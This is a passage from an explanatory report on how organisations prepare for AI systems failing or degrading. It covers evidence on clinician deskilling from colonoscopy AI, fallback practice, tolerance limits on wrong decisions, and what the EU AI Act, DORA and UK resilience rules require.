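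Shelby sorts AI systems by what would happen without them. A system is *substitutable* if the organisation could adopt another model or supplier within an acceptable time, *degradable* if it could continue with a reduced or manual service, and *irreducible* if the service would stop. In one of his invented examples, a bank replaces its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model and then dismantles the rules. This makes the model irreducible, even if the bank has recorded it as something else. The hospital's model would also become irreducible if managers filled the nurses' spare hours with other work. Shelby offers no field evidence for his framework, but the arithmetic above supports his point about resources.

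### Whether AI weakens unaided skill

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

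The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Doctors look for growths while withdrawing the camera and find fewer when they hurry, but Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long withdrawal took. Venet Osmani, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired. He also questions whether doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The patients differed as well, but at least one difference should have raised the detection rate, because the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas.

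In the study, the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, but the study may have been too small to confirm the change. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed level. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that the study's secondary results are hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss because they did not fall significantly, but the drop in adenomas per colonoscopy makes this argument only partly convincing.

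van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, interpret the drop as *skill reallocation*. Doctors who can rely on AI to point out growths may spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. This becomes unsafe only if the organisation does not preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply to the letter and other comments, Budzyń and his co-authors describe their own study as hypothesis-generating.

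A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

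| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. AI had not helped these doctors find more growths, which suggests that they relied on it little and would lose less without it.

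Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade after doctors stop using AI. For a hospital planning a fallback, the Polish results are more worrying, because staff who switch to a manual method on the day a model fails will have been using AI until then. The Norwegian figures for the last phase are averages over a longer period, which could obscure poor performance in the first week.

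Other studies suggest that how well a skill lasts without practice depends on the kind of skill. The pilots tested by Casner and colleagues could still fly by hand fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off. They had more frequent and more serious problems with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. By contrast, *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that the precision of a manual approach differed between groups with different amounts of practice and training. The bedside rule needs mostly mental skills, such as noticing that a reading doesn't fit the patient. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with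 3.86 for people who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may simply have asked more often.

### Practice without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off" practice, in routine work or in simulation, but they cite no trial showing that it preserves skill. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that it does. Doctors did almost half of the later colonoscopies without AI (648 of 1,382, by Osmani's count), and their detection rate in those still fell. If AI caused the drop, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Pedersen and colleagues describe a more encouraging study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline over three years after AI arrived. They caution that doctors may have been improving with time anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

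How often staff should practise depends on how quickly they forget. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skills in emergency airway care and defibrillation decline within four to six months of training, while skill in placing dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, practical scores fell from 16.3 to 14.8 within two months of a refresher course. But trainees kept part of the benefit, as they still started helping the baby breathe sooner than before the course, after 70 seconds instead of 84. A hospital could begin with an exercise every three months, then adjust the interval based on how much staff have forgotten.

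Turning the model off for four days a year so that staff can practise with the bedside rule would miss at least 40 patients whom the working model would have caught. If practice raises the number of patients staff catch with the rule from 24 a day to 30, and the hospital needs the rule for ten days a year, staff would catch 60 more patients a year, which only just justifies the practice.

The hospital can get much of the same practice without turning the model off. Nurses could score a sample of patients by hand before seeing the model's scores, while the alarms continue as usual. Comparing their scores with a correct calculation gives k in the formula above. The hospital would still need an occasional full exercise, perhaps with simulated patients, to test whether it can find enough staff.

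*Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) also recommends having people periodically do tasks without the AI, and holding rehearsals in which the AI is unavailable or gives degraded output. General training in coping with stress is a poor substitute. The paper cites an analysis of 37 studies in which workplace resilience programmes had a small effect soon after training (0.26 standard deviations) that shrank to 0.07 by a later follow-up.

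Whatever form the practice takes, the hospital needs to know how well staff worked before it introduced the AI. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues recommend measuring performance before, during and after AI is introduced. Their advice is expert opinion, because they found no prospective studies to base it on.

### Setting a limit on wrong decisions

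Tests and exercises need a standard for what counts as good enough. British financial regulators require firms to set an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption to a service that a firm can accept. Firms often express it in hours offline, which does not cover silent degradation. Shelby therefore proposes a second limit, on incorrect output, and wants firms to decide in advance when a degrading model counts as failed.

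The invented hospital might set two limits:

- No ward goes more than two hours without scores from either the model or the rule.
- No incident causes more than 100 extra missed patients.

If the degraded model runs for d days and staff then use the rule for r days, the second limit requires

20d + 10r ≤ 100

A repair that takes ten days uses up the whole allowance, even if the hospital detects the failure at once. If the repair takes five days, the hospital has two and a half days to detect the failure. With a better fallback rule that catches 35 patients, the condition becomes 20d + 5r ≤ 100, and a ten-day repair also leaves two and a half days for detection. The hospital can meet its limit through faster detection, faster repair or a better fallback, and can choose the cheapest.

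Shelby suggests checking outputs against a *canary set*, a fixed group of cases with known answers. Running the model on these cases every day would reveal an unannounced update by the supplier, because their scores would change. It would not reveal a change in the patients, because the test cases stay the same. Shelby acknowledges that monitoring is much harder when a firm rents a model whose workings it cannot see, so such a firm relies more on outcomes to monitor it.

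### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some of this preparation for *high-risk* systems, which include systems that score individuals' credit and many AI medical devices. Some duties fall on *providers*, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and others on *deployers*, such as hospitals that use it.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, spot anomalies and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. The article does not specify how quickly they must be able to act, or what should replace the advice once they have stopped the system.

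According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. They must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for which the article gives no figure, and providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions. Backup and fail-safe plans are optional, because the article lists them only as things that a provider's redundancy "may include". Providers of systems that keep learning in use must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect later inputs.

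*Recital 75*, in the AI Act's explanatory introduction, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for a system to safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside preset boundaries.

Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, for example to health or safety, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The article does not require them to have a manual method ready, to practise it or to limit the number of wrong decisions. The invented hospital could therefore have to switch its model off without being required by this article to have nurses who can use the bedside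 rule.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The amendment postponing them took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). Shelby's paper, from earlier that month, describes the postponement as provisional. The duties begin on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. A hospital warning model that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

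### Rules that already apply to financial firms

Financial firms have had to prepare for technology failures for longer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and the UK's operational-resilience rules both cover AI that supports a financial service. The table is based on Shelby's summary of these rules.

| | EU: DORA | UK rules |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2025 | Fully since 2025 |
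| Starting point | The firm's information and communication technology | The services that matter most to customers and markets |
| Main duties | Manage technology risks, classify and report incidents, test resilience, manage risks from suppliers | Set impact tolerances, map what each service depends on, stay within tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios |
| Critical suppliers | European oversight | The Treasury can designate them for supervision |

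The UK approach is closer to the idea of a protected function, because a firm has to show that the service continues whichever technology fails. DORA focuses more on the technology, including how firms test it and report incidents. Regulators did not write either set of rules mainly for models that fail without obvious signs. But according to Shelby, a UK firm may limit the "duration or extent" of disruption, so a bank could set a limit on wrong credit decisions under the existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority has said it does not intend to write rules specifically for AI.

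Supervising suppliers matters because many firms may depend on the same model. A bank can test what happens when it loses its supplier, but it can't see whether its competitors would all turn to the same backup on the same day. Shelby reports that commentators expect the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud companies, which would let regulators examine this shared risk.

The EU's AI Act and DORA overlap for banks. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a bank meets its duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with the internal governance rules in financial law. DORA has required EU banks that score loan applicants with AI to include the model in their resilience testing since January 2025, almost three years before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin.
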